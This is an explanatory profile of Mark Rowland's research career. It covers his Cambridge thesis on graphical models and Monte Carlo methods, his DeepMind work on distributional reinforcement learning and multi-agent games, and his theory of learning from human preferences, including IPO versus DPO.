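# Mark Rowland: career and research, from a Cambridge PhD to Google DeepMind

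## How did Mark Rowland get from Cambridge mathematics to DeepMind?

Mark Rowland is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and works mainly on the mathematics and algorithms of reinforcement learning. Rowland studied mathematics at the University of Cambridge, stayed for a doctorate in machine learning, and first worked at DeepMind as an intern during the doctorate. Rowland's thesis addresses two older problems: how to find the most likely state of a system of linked variables, and how to get accurate estimates from a small number of random samples. It has little to do with reinforcement learning.

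Rowland describes reinforcement learning as a field in which agents get positive and negative feedback on their performance and aim to improve. An agent is a program that, at each step, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, usually with a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three successive steps makes a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy and surroundings can both be random, so the return can be random too, and the value function gives its average from each state. Researchers also need to measure how much two probability distributions differ, and a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence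 from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over all outcomes, weighted by p. From a fair coin to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is about 0.51; in the opposite direction it is about 0.37. Because of this asymmetry, it is not a true distance. It also ignores how far apart the outcomes themselves are, which matters when the outcomes are returns.

### Education

Rowland took a BA and an MMath at Cambridge, concentrating on probability and algebra in the final year, according to a profile on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group website. Nathanaël Berestycki supervised Rowland's final-year essay, "Mixing Times of Random Transpositions", which draws on both subjects. A random transposition swaps two randomly chosen items in a list, such as cards in a deck, and the mixing time is roughly the number of swaps needed to make the order close to uniformly random. The profile gives no years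 for these degrees.

Rowland then did a PhD at Clare College, Cambridge, supervised by Richard Turner of the Machine Learning Group and John Aston of the Statistical Laboratory. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for it through the Cambridge Centre for Analysis, a doctoral training centre. The thesis, *Structure in Machine Learning: Graphical Models and Monte Carlo Methods*, is dated 20 July 2018. In the abstract, Rowland notes a gap between how well many approximate algorithms work in practice and what theory can explain, and describes closing that gap as an important research task.

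### When a linear program gives the exact answer

A graphical model is a set of random variables, drawn as points, with lines between those that directly influence each other. Every point and line contributes to the total score of a configuration, which is a choice of values for all the variables. Higher-scoring configurations are more probable, so finding the most probable one means finding the one with the highest score. With 50 variables that can each be 0 or 1, there are about a thousand trillion configurations, so trying them all is impractical.

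A standard way around this is to turn the search into a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints and which computers can solve efficiently. A fraction between 0 and 1 replaces each variable and represents the probability that the variable equals 1. Each linked pair also gets a fraction, the probability that both variables equal 1. Ideally the constraints would force all these fractions to come from a single joint distribution over all the variables, but the number of constraints needed grows far too fast. The basic relaxation only requires the fractions to be consistent within each pair. It allows every real configuration but also some impossible ones, so its best score may be too high but is never too low. If its best solution consists of whole numbers, that solution is a real configuration, the answer is exact, and the relaxation is called "tight".

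Three variables are enough to break it. Suppose that each pair in a triangle scores 1 if its two members disagree. Three variables share two possible values, so at least one pair must agree, and the true maximum is 2. In terms of fractions, the probability that variables 1 and 2 disagree is q₁ + q₂ − 2q₁₂. The basic relaxation allows every single fraction to be one half and every pair fraction to be 0. Each pair then disagrees with certainty, like a coin flip and its opposite, and the reported score is 3. No joint distribution over three variables behaves like this, but no pair reveals the trouble. The next relaxation up checks triplets as well, and one of its constraints is

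q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₂₃ ≥ q₁ + q₂ + q₃ − 1.

The total score is twice the sum of the single fractions minus twice the sum of the pair fractions, so this constraint caps it at the correct value, 2.

Triplet constraints are exact for only some models, and in the first half of his thesis Rowland studies when they, or constraints on larger clusters, are guaranteed to be exact. An older guarantee depends only on the graph's treewidth, a whole number that measures how far the graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1 and an n-by-n grid has treewidth n. Triplet constraints are exact on any graph of treewidth 2 or less, whatever the scores, but few graphs have a treewidth that low.

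In *Tightness of LP Relaxations for Almost Balanced Models*, Weller, Rowland and Sontag (2016) found a condition that combines shape with scores. Attractive links pull two variables towards the same value, and repulsive links push them apart. A model is balanced if no closed loop contains an odd number of repulsive links, and earlier researchers had shown that even the basic relaxation is exact for balanced models. A model is almost balanced if removing one variable leaves a balanced one. The triangle is an example, because it has three repulsive links and deleting any corner leaves a single link and no loop. Weller, Rowland and Sontag proved that the triplet relaxation is exact for every almost balanced model, and for any model that splits into almost balanced blocks when cut at single variables. Their result covers some models with high treewidth. For example, if all the links in a 100-by-100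 grid are attractive and one extra variable is joined to every point by links of either sign, the treewidth is at least 100, but the triplet relaxation still finds the most likely configuration.

In outline, the proof fixes the special variable at some fraction between 0 and 1 and optimises everything else in the relaxation. The best score then varies linearly with that fraction, so it reaches its maximum at 0 or 1. Setting the special variable to whichever of these gives the maximum does not lower the best score, and it leaves a balanced model, which the basic relaxation already solves.

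A second condition depends only on the graph's shape. Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan had shown in 2004 that for a graph of treewidth r it is enough to check clusters of r + 1 variables. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge researcher who wrote many papers with Rowland in these years, had shown that the treewidth condition is also necessary for clusters of two and three. Rowland, Pacchiano and Weller (2017), in *Conditions Beyond Treewidth for Tightness of Higher-Order LP Relaxations*, showed that it is not necessary for clusters of four. Any graph whose treewidth exceeds 3 can be reduced to one of four small graphs by deleting points and lines and merging neighbours: the complete graph on five points, the octahedron, the Wagner graph or the pentagonal prism. For each of the four, they broke the search for scores that would make the relaxation overshoot into a manageable number of linear programs,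 and found such scores only for the complete graph on five points. The relaxation is exact for all scores on the other three, even though their treewidth is too high for the 2004 guarantee. They did not settle which other graphs can make the relaxation inexact with clusters of four.

Rowland also studied how rewriting a model affects its relaxation. *Uprooting and Rerooting Higher-Order Graphical Models* (Rowland and Weller, 2017) extended a method that Weller had devised for models with pairwise scores to models with scores on larger groups of variables. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, explained that uprooting adds one variable so that flipping all the variables together leaves the probability unchanged. Rerooting then fixes a different variable, which returns the model to its original size. A solution of the new model translates directly into a solution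 of the old one, but the new model may be easier to solve.

The triangle shows why this can help. Its score depends only on disagreements, so it already has the required symmetry, and one can fix the first variable at 0. Each of the two remaining variables then adds 1 to the score if it equals 1, and the score rises by another 1 if they disagree. The basic relaxation gives 2 on this smaller model, compared with 3 on the triangle. The triplet relaxation gives 2 on both. Rowland and Weller proved that it is the only "universally rooted" relaxation in its family, meaning that its result doesn't depend on which variable is fixed. For the others the choice can matter, and the thesis gives a quick rule of thumb for making it. In their experiments, rerooting could improve accuracy significantly with almost no extra computation.

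### Making random samples orthogonal

The second half of the thesis is about Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging over random samples. The samples are normally independent, but Rowland and several co-authors showed that making them orthogonal, or at right angles to one another, often improves the estimate.

The squared length of the vector (3, 4) is 9 + 16 = 25. One can estimate it by drawing a random direction with Gaussian (bell-curve) entries, taking its dot product with the vector, and squaring the result. This gives 25 on average, but the spread is wide. The mean of two independent draws has a standard deviation of 25, as large as the quantity being estimated. The two directions may point almost the same way and measure nearly the same thing twice. If they are instead perpendicular and have the same fixed length, scaled so that the average comes out right, the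 estimate is exactly 25 by Pythagoras' theorem, however one turns the pair. If the directions lie along the axes, the contributions are 9 and 16; if one lies along the vector, they are 25 and 0. The length must be fixed because perpendicular directions with random Gaussian lengths still leave some error.

In practice, projections are used to compress long vectors, so there are fewer projections than dimensions and some error remains. Choromanski, Rowland and Weller (2017) calculated how much in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Structured Random Orthogonal Embeddings*. With n dimensions and m projections, orthogonality multiplies the mean squared error by about (n − m)/(n − 1), apart from correction terms. For 512 projections of a vector with 1,024 entries, that roughly halves the error. Felix Yu and colleagues had earlier shown that orthogonality improves accuracy, but only in the limit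 of many dimensions and for one application. The 2017 guarantee holds for any number of dimensions.

The orthogonal version can also take less time and memory. Krzysztof Choromanski, then at Google's robotics research group, and his two co-authors built their projections from Hadamard matrices, tables of plus and minus signs with perpendicular rows, and flipped signs at random between multiplications. A fast algorithm multiplies by such a matrix without storing it. In the example above, ordinary random projections take about half a million multiplications per vector, while three Hadamard steps take some 30,000 additions and subtractions. A variant with complex numbers halves the mean squared error again. People usually expect greater accuracy to require more time or memory, and Rowland calls it surprising in his thesis that these fast methods improve on independent samples in accuracy, time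 and memory.

This part of the doctorate overlapped with reinforcement learning. At the end of 2018, in *Geometrically Coupled Monte Carlo Sampling*, Rowland, Choromanski and colleagues asked what joint arrangement of samples gives the smallest average error across a class of functions. Good arrangements spread the samples out, and if the samples come in opposite pairs, the best arrangement under their assumptions makes the pairs orthogonal to each other. When each sample is a full set of weights for a robot's policy, testing it in simulation takes far more computation than drawing it, so drawing samples more carefully adds little to the total. They used the method to learn walking policies for a simulated four-legged robot. In another 2018 paper, listed among the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's publications, Choromanski, Rowland, Turner, Weller and Vikas Sindhwani applied orthogonal samples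 to a standard set of simulated robotics tasks and solved most of them with neural networks of fewer than 300 parameters.

### Other doctoral papers

Rowland also worked on several projects outside the thesis's two main themes, three of them with Turner. *Black-Box Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2016), with José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Yingzhen Li, Thang Bui, Daniel Hernández-Lobato and Turner, fits a simple distribution to an intractable one. Its parameter, alpha, adjusts the method between two established techniques, and a value halfway between them usually gave better predictions than either. *Magnetic Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016), with Nilesh Tripuraneni, Zoubin Ghahramani and Turner, modifies a sampling method that simulates a particle moving through the space of possible values. The particle moves as if in a magnetic field, and in several examples it explored the space faster.

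*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which Rowland wrote with Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani, is about neural networks with random weights. As the layers grow wider, the function such a network computes converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Radford Neal had shown this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and the paper extends his result to deep networks. In another paper, with Maria Lomeli, Arthur Gretton and Ghahramani, Rowland returned to permutations, a topic from his undergraduate essay, and used them to compare incomplete rankings.

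The computer science bibliography dblp lists twelve conference papers from 2016 to 2018 under *Mark Rowland 0001*. Weller, Rowland's most frequent collaborator in those years, co-wrote seven of them, Turner six and Choromanski four. Two others came out of DeepMind.

### The move to DeepMind

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, October 2017) proposed a way for an agent to learn the whole distribution of its return instead of only the average. The title page lists Rowland at the University of Cambridge, with a footnote that reads "Contributed during an internship at DeepMind." A few months later, *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) listed the same affiliation and internship credit.

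In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos published C51, an algorithm that played Atari video games better than its predecessors, but existing theory did not explain the particular techniques it used. Both internship papers set out to supply missing theory in what was a new subject for Rowland, much as the thesis had done for linear programs and orthogonal samples. Neither Rowland nor DeepMind has published an account of the hiring, so this work cannot be assumed to be the reason for it.

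Rowland's home page and Cambridge profile don't give a starting date for the permanent post either, so it has to be estimated from the affiliations on papers. The paper on geometrically coupled sampling, from NeurIPS in December 2018, lists Rowland at Cambridge with a university email address. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in February 2019, lists Rowland at DeepMind with a Google address. Taken at face value, the two papers suggest that Rowland moved in the winter of 2018–19, by February at the latest. However, researchers often list the institution where they did the work even if they have left it by the time of publication, so Rowland may have started earlier, perhaps soon after the thesis date of July 2018.

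## What has Rowland contributed to predicting the whole distribution of rewards?

Suppose that one action always returns 1, while another returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both have an average return of 1, so an agent that stores only averages can't tell them apart. An agent that knows the distributions can also consider the variance, or the probability that the return falls below some threshold. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) mention another reason to predict distributions, which is that a distribution gives an agent more to learn from than a single number. Researchers suspect that this is why neural-network agents that predict distributions perform well, even when they choose actions by the average alone.

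Rowland has worked on predicting reward distributions since the DeepMind internship, often with Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos. The main difficulty is that a computer can store only a limited set of numbers for each distribution. Rowland's papers propose ways to choose those numbers, and study whether the learning algorithms converge and how far their final predictions are from the true distributions.

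### The gap that C51 left

Agents often use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which lets them learn before they have seen a complete return by using their current estimate of the return from the next state. TD learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) used a version of this equation for whole distributions. The update takes the next state's distribution, shrinks it towards zero by the discount factor, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results over all possible rewards and next states.

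They proved that, for a fixed policy, repeating this update converges to the true distributions from any starting guess. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If one guess puts all its probability on 10 and another on 11, the distance between them is 1, and an update with a discount factor of 0.9 cuts it to 0.9. Mathematicians call an update a contraction if it shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor. The KL divergence between the same two guesses is infinite before and after the update, because they have no outcome in common.

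Their algorithm, C51, stores probabilities for 51 fixed, evenly spaced returns. After the shrinking and shifting, the returns usually fall between these grid points, so C51 splits the probability of each between the two nearest points in proportion to their closeness. On a grid of 0, 5 and 10, a return of 7 becomes a 60% chance of 5 and a 40% chance of 10. C51 then takes a small step that reduces the KL divergence from this target to its prediction. The convergence proof covers neither the splitting nor the KL step. C51 could not simply minimise the Wasserstein distance instead, because doing so on random samples generally gives the wrong answer.

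### Learning quantiles

Dabney and colleagues reversed C51's representation by using N movable points, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. This removes the splitting step and the need to know the range of returns in advance. The best position for each point, measured by Wasserstein distance, is a quantile. The τ-quantile is the value below which a fraction τ of the outcomes fall, and point i belongs at the quantile with τ = (2i − 1)/(2N). For four points, the values of τ are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, the midpoints of four equal intervals between 0 and 1.

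Quantile regression, a method more common in economics than in machine learning, finds these positions from individual samples. For a sample z and an estimate θ, the loss is

τ(z − θ) if z ≥ θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − z) if z < θ.

At τ = 0.875, an estimate that is 1 too low has a loss of 0.875, and one that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.125. (The paper's formula gives these weights, but its prose swaps them.) Each sample above the estimate therefore pushes it up seven times as hard as a sample below pushes it down. The pushes balance when 87.5% of the samples fall below the estimate, which is where the 0.875-quantile lies.

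In reinforcement learning, the sample is the reward plus the discounted position of one of the next state's points. In practice, the algorithm compares each point with all N of these samples and averages the resulting adjustments. It uses only the direction of each error, so no point moves by more than the learning rate in one update.

Dabney and colleagues proved that the exact version of this procedure is a contraction. A Bellman update followed by moving the points to the new quantiles multiplies the largest gap between matching quantiles by at most the discount factor, so the procedure has a single fixed point. They also stated that the sample-based version converges to this point, but a full proof did not appear until 2023.

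For a test on 57 Atari games, they adapted DQN, an earlier DeepMind agent, to output 200 points for each action. The new agent, QR-DQN, still chose the action with the highest average. Its median score was 211% of a human baseline, compared with 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN. The gain over C51 was 33 percentage points, or about 19% in relative terms, though the paper describes it as 33%. Some of the gain came from smoothing the loss near zero rather than from the quantiles. Without the smoothing, the median was 199%. The comparison used each agent's best score at any point in training. QR-DQN beat all the earlier agents in the comparison on both mean and median, but in a tenth of the games every algorithm stayed below 10% of the human score.

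### What a few quantiles miss

The estimated mean can be wrong, as with the risky action from the beginning of this section, which returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. With four points, the highest midpoint is 0.875, which is below 0.9, so all four points are at 0 and the estimated mean is 0 instead of 1. An agent with these estimates would prefer a certain return of 0.1 to the risky action. With ten points, the highest midpoint is 0.95, so nine points are at 0, one is at 10, and the estimated mean is exactly 1.

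The error doesn't shrink steadily in between. Six points give an estimate of about 1.67. With five points, the top midpoint is exactly 0.9, and any value from 0 to 10 counts as a 0.9-quantile, so the estimated mean can be anything from 0 to 2.

C51's grid does better here because its splitting rule preserves the average (60% of 5 plus 40% of 10 is 7) as long as the returns stay within the grid, although it exaggerates the spread. In the 2019 paper on statistics and samples, Rowland and colleagues found a general reason for such errors. They asked which summaries of a state's return distribution can be calculated from the same summaries at the next states. The mean can, and so can the mean and variance together.

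The median return from a state can't always be computed from the medians of its possible next states. Suppose there is no immediate reward or discounting, and the next state is A or B with equal probability. In one case, A always returns 0, while B returns 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. In another, A returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise, while B always returns 10. The medians of A and B are 0 and 10 in both cases, but the starting state's median is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second.

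Rowland and colleagues considered every finite set of summaries that are averages of some function of the return. They proved that the only sets that work are equivalent to the first few moments, which are the averages of the return, its square, its cube and so on. C51's summaries don't work, and the researchers showed that quantiles don't either. Both methods therefore keep some error even with unlimited data, but the average error across the stored summaries shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of summaries.

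They also tried storing expectiles, which come from squaring the errors in the quantile loss. The middle expectile is the mean, so this method learns the mean exactly. When they treated the stored expectiles as sample returns, the learned distribution collapsed to a single value. The method worked once they computed a set of sample returns that had those expectiles and updated from the samples instead. On Atari, an agent with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher mean score than QR-DQN with 200 quantiles. They suspected that getting the mean right was part of the reason.

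### Do the algorithms converge?

The second internship paper supplied much of the missing explanation for C51. Rowland and colleagues used the Cramér distance, which squares the difference between two cumulative distribution functions, adds it up over all possible returns and takes the square root. Under this distance, C51's splitting rule gives the closest distribution on the grid. The rule never increases the distance between two guesses, so combining it with the Bellman update gives a contraction whose rate is the square root of the discount factor. As the grid gets finer, the fixed point approaches the true distribution.

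They then proved that learning from samples converges with probability 1, but only for a modified algorithm that replaces C51's KL step with a weighted average of the old prediction and the target. They left open whether the KL step itself converges. Kastner, Rowland and colleagues returned to this question in *Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Kullback-Leibler Divergence: Convergence and Asymptotics*, which ML Anthology lists as a paper at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

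Quantile learning was harder to analyse because the average update can jump when a point moves slightly, and there can be many fixed points, as in the example with five points. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, published in a journal in 2024, Rowland and colleagues proved that the estimates still converge with probability 1 to the set of fixed points. When the learning rate is small, the noise averages out and the estimates nearly follow the path of a differential equation. Where the equation jumps, the proof allows a range of directions instead of just one.

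It is easiest to see why the paths converge to the fixed point when there is only one and there are no jumps. An exact update would bring every quantile estimate to within the discount factor times the largest current error of its final value, so it must move the estimate with the largest error closer. The sampled update moves that estimate in the same direction on average, so the largest error keeps falling.

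The result requires rewards with a finite mean, while proofs for classical TD learning usually also require a finite variance. A huge reward can change a TD estimate by a large amount, but it can't move a quantile estimate by more than the learning rate. The paper also bounds the error at the fixed points. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10, and the Wasserstein distance from the true return distribution is at most 50 divided by the number of quantiles, or 0.25 for 200 quantiles.

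The theorem doesn't give the speed of convergence. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that, with well-chosen learning rates, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of updates. A hundred times as many updates therefore make the error about ten times smaller.

### Estimating the mean from the distribution

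Averaging a state's quantiles gives an estimate of its mean return, and this estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, found that it is often more accurate than the estimate from classical TD learning after a limited number of updates. They compared the two methods in nine small environments that combined three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward, and repeated each run 1,000 times. With 128 quantiles and the best learning rate for each method, quantile learning had the lower error in every environment with random transitions, even when the rewards were not random. Classical TD learning was far better in the fully deterministic environment.

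The size of the updates explains much of this. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 1,000 moves a TD estimate by 100 but a quantile by less than 0.1. Small updates protect quantile learning from noise, and its advantage was large when the rewards had infinite variance. But they are a handicap when the estimate really is far off. Rowland calls this a bias-variance trade-off, because quantile learning has less noise but some permanent error. Using 16 quantiles worked about as well as using 128, but using only one did worse than TD learning in several environments.

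Rowland and colleagues also tested a variant with equally limited updates that learned the quantiles of just one step of randomness and used the estimated mean for everything after it. It generally did worse, and its updates often had several times the variance. This suggests that learning the distribution of the full return reduces noise beyond the effect of limiting the updates. Categorical methods don't have this benefit. Earlier work, including Lyle, Castro and Bellemare's *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), had shown that in many circumstances they estimate the mean exactly as TD learning does.

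### How much data the distribution needs

Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that learning the whole distribution of rewards takes essentially no more data than learning its mean, even though the distribution contains far more information. They assumed a fixed policy, a finite number of states, and a simulator that produces a set number of random next states from each one.

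Rowland and colleagues developed an algorithm that can run in practice and estimates the whole distribution of rewards with as many samples as estimating the mean requires, apart from logarithmic factors. With discount factor γ, estimating the mean to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples per state. Estimating the distribution can't take fewer, because an accurate distribution yields an accurate mean. Zhang and colleagues published the previous guarantee for distributions in 2023. It required on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples, which is 100 times as many at a discount factor of 0.99, and their algorithm needed too much memory to run without further approximation.

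The algorithm treats the observed frequencies of the next states as the true probabilities and uses a fixed grid like C51's. With cumulative probabilities, each updated number is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the fixed point solves a system of linear equations. The algorithm solves this system directly instead of repeating the update. Setting everything to zero would also satisfy the equations, so it first fixes the total probability in each state at 1, which leaves only one solution. With 100 states and 100 grid points there are 9,900 unknowns, and the time for a standard solver grows with the cube of that number. In experiments, its performance relative to quantile methods depended on the discount factor and how random the environment was.

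### The textbook

Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023) brought the subject together in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a 384-page textbook published by MIT Press in May 2023 and free to read online. It covers the mathematics of random returns, ways to compute and estimate their distributions, how to make decisions with them, and applications from finance to computational neuroscience. The research papers build on the book. For example, the paper proving that quantile learning converges generalises an algorithm that first appeared in the book and improves on the book's error bound. Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan both endorsed the textbook.

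### Changing policies and large problems

Most of these results are about evaluating a fixed policy. Bellemare and colleagues showed in 2017 that when the agent also improves its policy, the average returns still converge to the best possible values but the distributions may not. The 2018 paper on C51 proved that the distributions also converge in this case for its modified algorithm, if there is only one optimal policy.

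In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues went further and sought a policy whose return distribution does best on a chosen measure, such as a measure of risk. Their method adds "stock", a record of the rewards so far, to the state because the best action can depend on it. An agent that needs a total of 10 and already has 9 should take a guaranteed reward of 1, but one that has only 5 should gamble on a small chance of 5 more. Earlier work with stock mostly concerned risk measures, and the 2025 paper extends the theory to other properties of the distribution.

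A larger limitation is that the convergence and sample-size proofs apply to small, "tabular" problems, in which the agent stores separate numbers for every state. Atari games have far too many possible screens for that, so the agent uses a neural network, which shares its parameters among all of them. An update for one screen then also changes the predictions for others, which the proofs don't cover. Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues made this criticism of the 2018 analysis of C51 in *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019). They proved convergence for a related method that shares parameters in a simple way, with each prediction a weighted sum of features of the state. However, its predictions were no longer guaranteed to be valid probabilities, and their results suggested that such methods may do worse than estimating the mean directly.

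Engineers have used quantile learning with neural networks to steer stratospheric balloons, drive simulated racing cars and discover new algorithms. Common explanations for its success, such as better internal representations, involve how distributional predictions interact with neural networks, and these proofs don't cover that interaction.

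## What has Rowland contributed to game theory and to training language models on human preferences?

At DeepMind, Rowland has also worked on games in which several agents learn at the same time and the best policy for each depends on what the others do. A single score per player can't describe players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and agents that learn by playing such games tend to keep cycling through strategies without settling. Rowland and colleagues met both problems again when they turned to language models in 2023, because people's preferences between a chatbot's answers can also form circles.

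### Ranking players and reaching equilibrium

Elo ratings, used in chess, predict the result of a match from the difference between the two players' ratings. Suppose one player always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo then gives both players in any match a 50% chance of winning, although the outcome is certain. The ranking method α-Rank avoids this problem by modelling a population that keeps switching to strategies that do better against the current ones. It ranks each strategy by how much time the population spends on it.

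*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), with Rowland and Shayegan Omidshafiei as equal first authors, shows how many matches α-Rank needs when results are noisy. Its algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each average payoff and samples matches until the ranges it has to compare no longer overlap. The number of matches grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference in payoff, so halving that difference requires about four times as many matches.

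A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Learning agents often fail to reach it. If one favours rock, the other learns to favour paper, the first moves to scissors, and so on. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020), which Rowland wrote with 12 others, proved that a common family of learning rules cycles like this in two-player games with hidden information where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium mixes all the actions, the policies keep returning close to where they started. Their average over time approaches the equilibrium, but averaging the policies of large neural networks is difficult.

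The remedy is to change the rewards. When a player takes action a, its reward falls by a penalty of η log(π(a)/μ(a)), where π is the player's policy, μ is a fixed reference policy and η sets the size of the penalty. The opponent's reward rises by the same amount, so the rewards still sum to zero. On average, the penalty is η times the KL divergence from π to μ. Learning now converges to a single point, the equilibrium of the altered game, which lies closer to μ than the original equilibrium does. Perolat and colleagues therefore make this equilibrium the new reference policy, solve the game again and repeat. These equilibria converge to the equilibrium of the original game.

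DeepMind used this method for Stratego, a board game in which two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A player has about 10⁶⁶ possible starting arrangements, too many for the search methods that work for poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describes DeepNash, an agent that learned only by playing against itself. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and placed third in the site's all-time ranking. Rowland was one of the paper's 34 authors, but not one of the three leads.

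### From comparisons to rewards

Developers of language models face a related problem when they train on human judgements. The model is a policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. People struggle to score responses consistently out of ten, but they can say which of two they prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into rewards in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that

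P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of about 1.4 means 80%. Elo ratings use the same idea, so a reward model can't represent a circle of preferences either. Developers then train the policy π to maximise its average score minus τ times the KL divergence from π to μ, where the reference policy μ is the model this training starts from. A larger τ keeps the trained model closer to μ.

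For any scores, the best policy has a known form: π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ). Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to devise direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, define

h = log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(μ(w)/μ(l)).

This measures how far training has shifted the balance towards w. The DPO loss is −log σ(τh), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and data are unlimited, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy.

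### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) put RLHF and DPO into one framework in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first released in October 2023. Their general objective is the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus τ times the KL divergence from π to μ. The response y comes from π, the policy in training, y′ comes from μ, the fixed policy that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, both methods correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds.

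Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, so the objective strongly rewards raising preferences that are already near 100%. If people always prefer w to l, the Bradley–Terry scores must be infinitely far apart, so the KL penalty stops working and the best policy never produces l, whatever the value of τ.

Few real preferences are certain, but small samples make many look that way. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it about half the time. With a single rater, every preference looks certain. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most preference datasets either use one rater or report only the majority's choice. RLHF has some accidental protection because developers regularise the reward model, which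 keeps its scores finite. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed setting Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1, and called the result identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which offers an alternative to both DPO and IPO, describes IPO as RLHF with an unusual reward, the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn from the reference policy.

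IPO needs no reward model either. The theory gives a target for h in every pair, but the target depends on how each response fares against all the others, which a dataset doesn't record. The researchers showed that one can replace it with 1/τ when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, without changing the best policy. Each comparison counts in both orders, which contributes (h − 1/τ)² and h². The sum is smallest halfway between the two targets, so the loss simplifies to

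(h − 1/(2τ))².

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a perfectly trained model makes the preferred one e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss rises once h passes the target. If those two responses are the only ones possible and one is always preferred, the best IPO policy chooses it 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Under DPO, that share approaches 100% at both settings.

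Their experiments used only three or four possible responses and no language model. The results confirmed that DPO could ignore the reference policy at every τ they tried, but couldn't show that IPO makes a better chatbot. Yunhao Tang and nine colleagues, including Rowland, followed with *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), which treats such methods as a family. DPO and IPO both depend on the data through h, but apply different functions to it.

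### What a fixed target can miss

In 2024, Chen and colleagues identified a drawback of the fixed target: the loss can reach zero while the worse response is still more likely than the better one. This happens whenever the reference gap, log(μ(w)/μ(l)), is below −1/(2τ). Suppose the gap is −6, so that the reference model makes the worse response about 400 times as likely. At τ = 0.1, perfect IPO training adds 5 and stops at −1, which leaves the worse response 2.7 times as likely as the better one.

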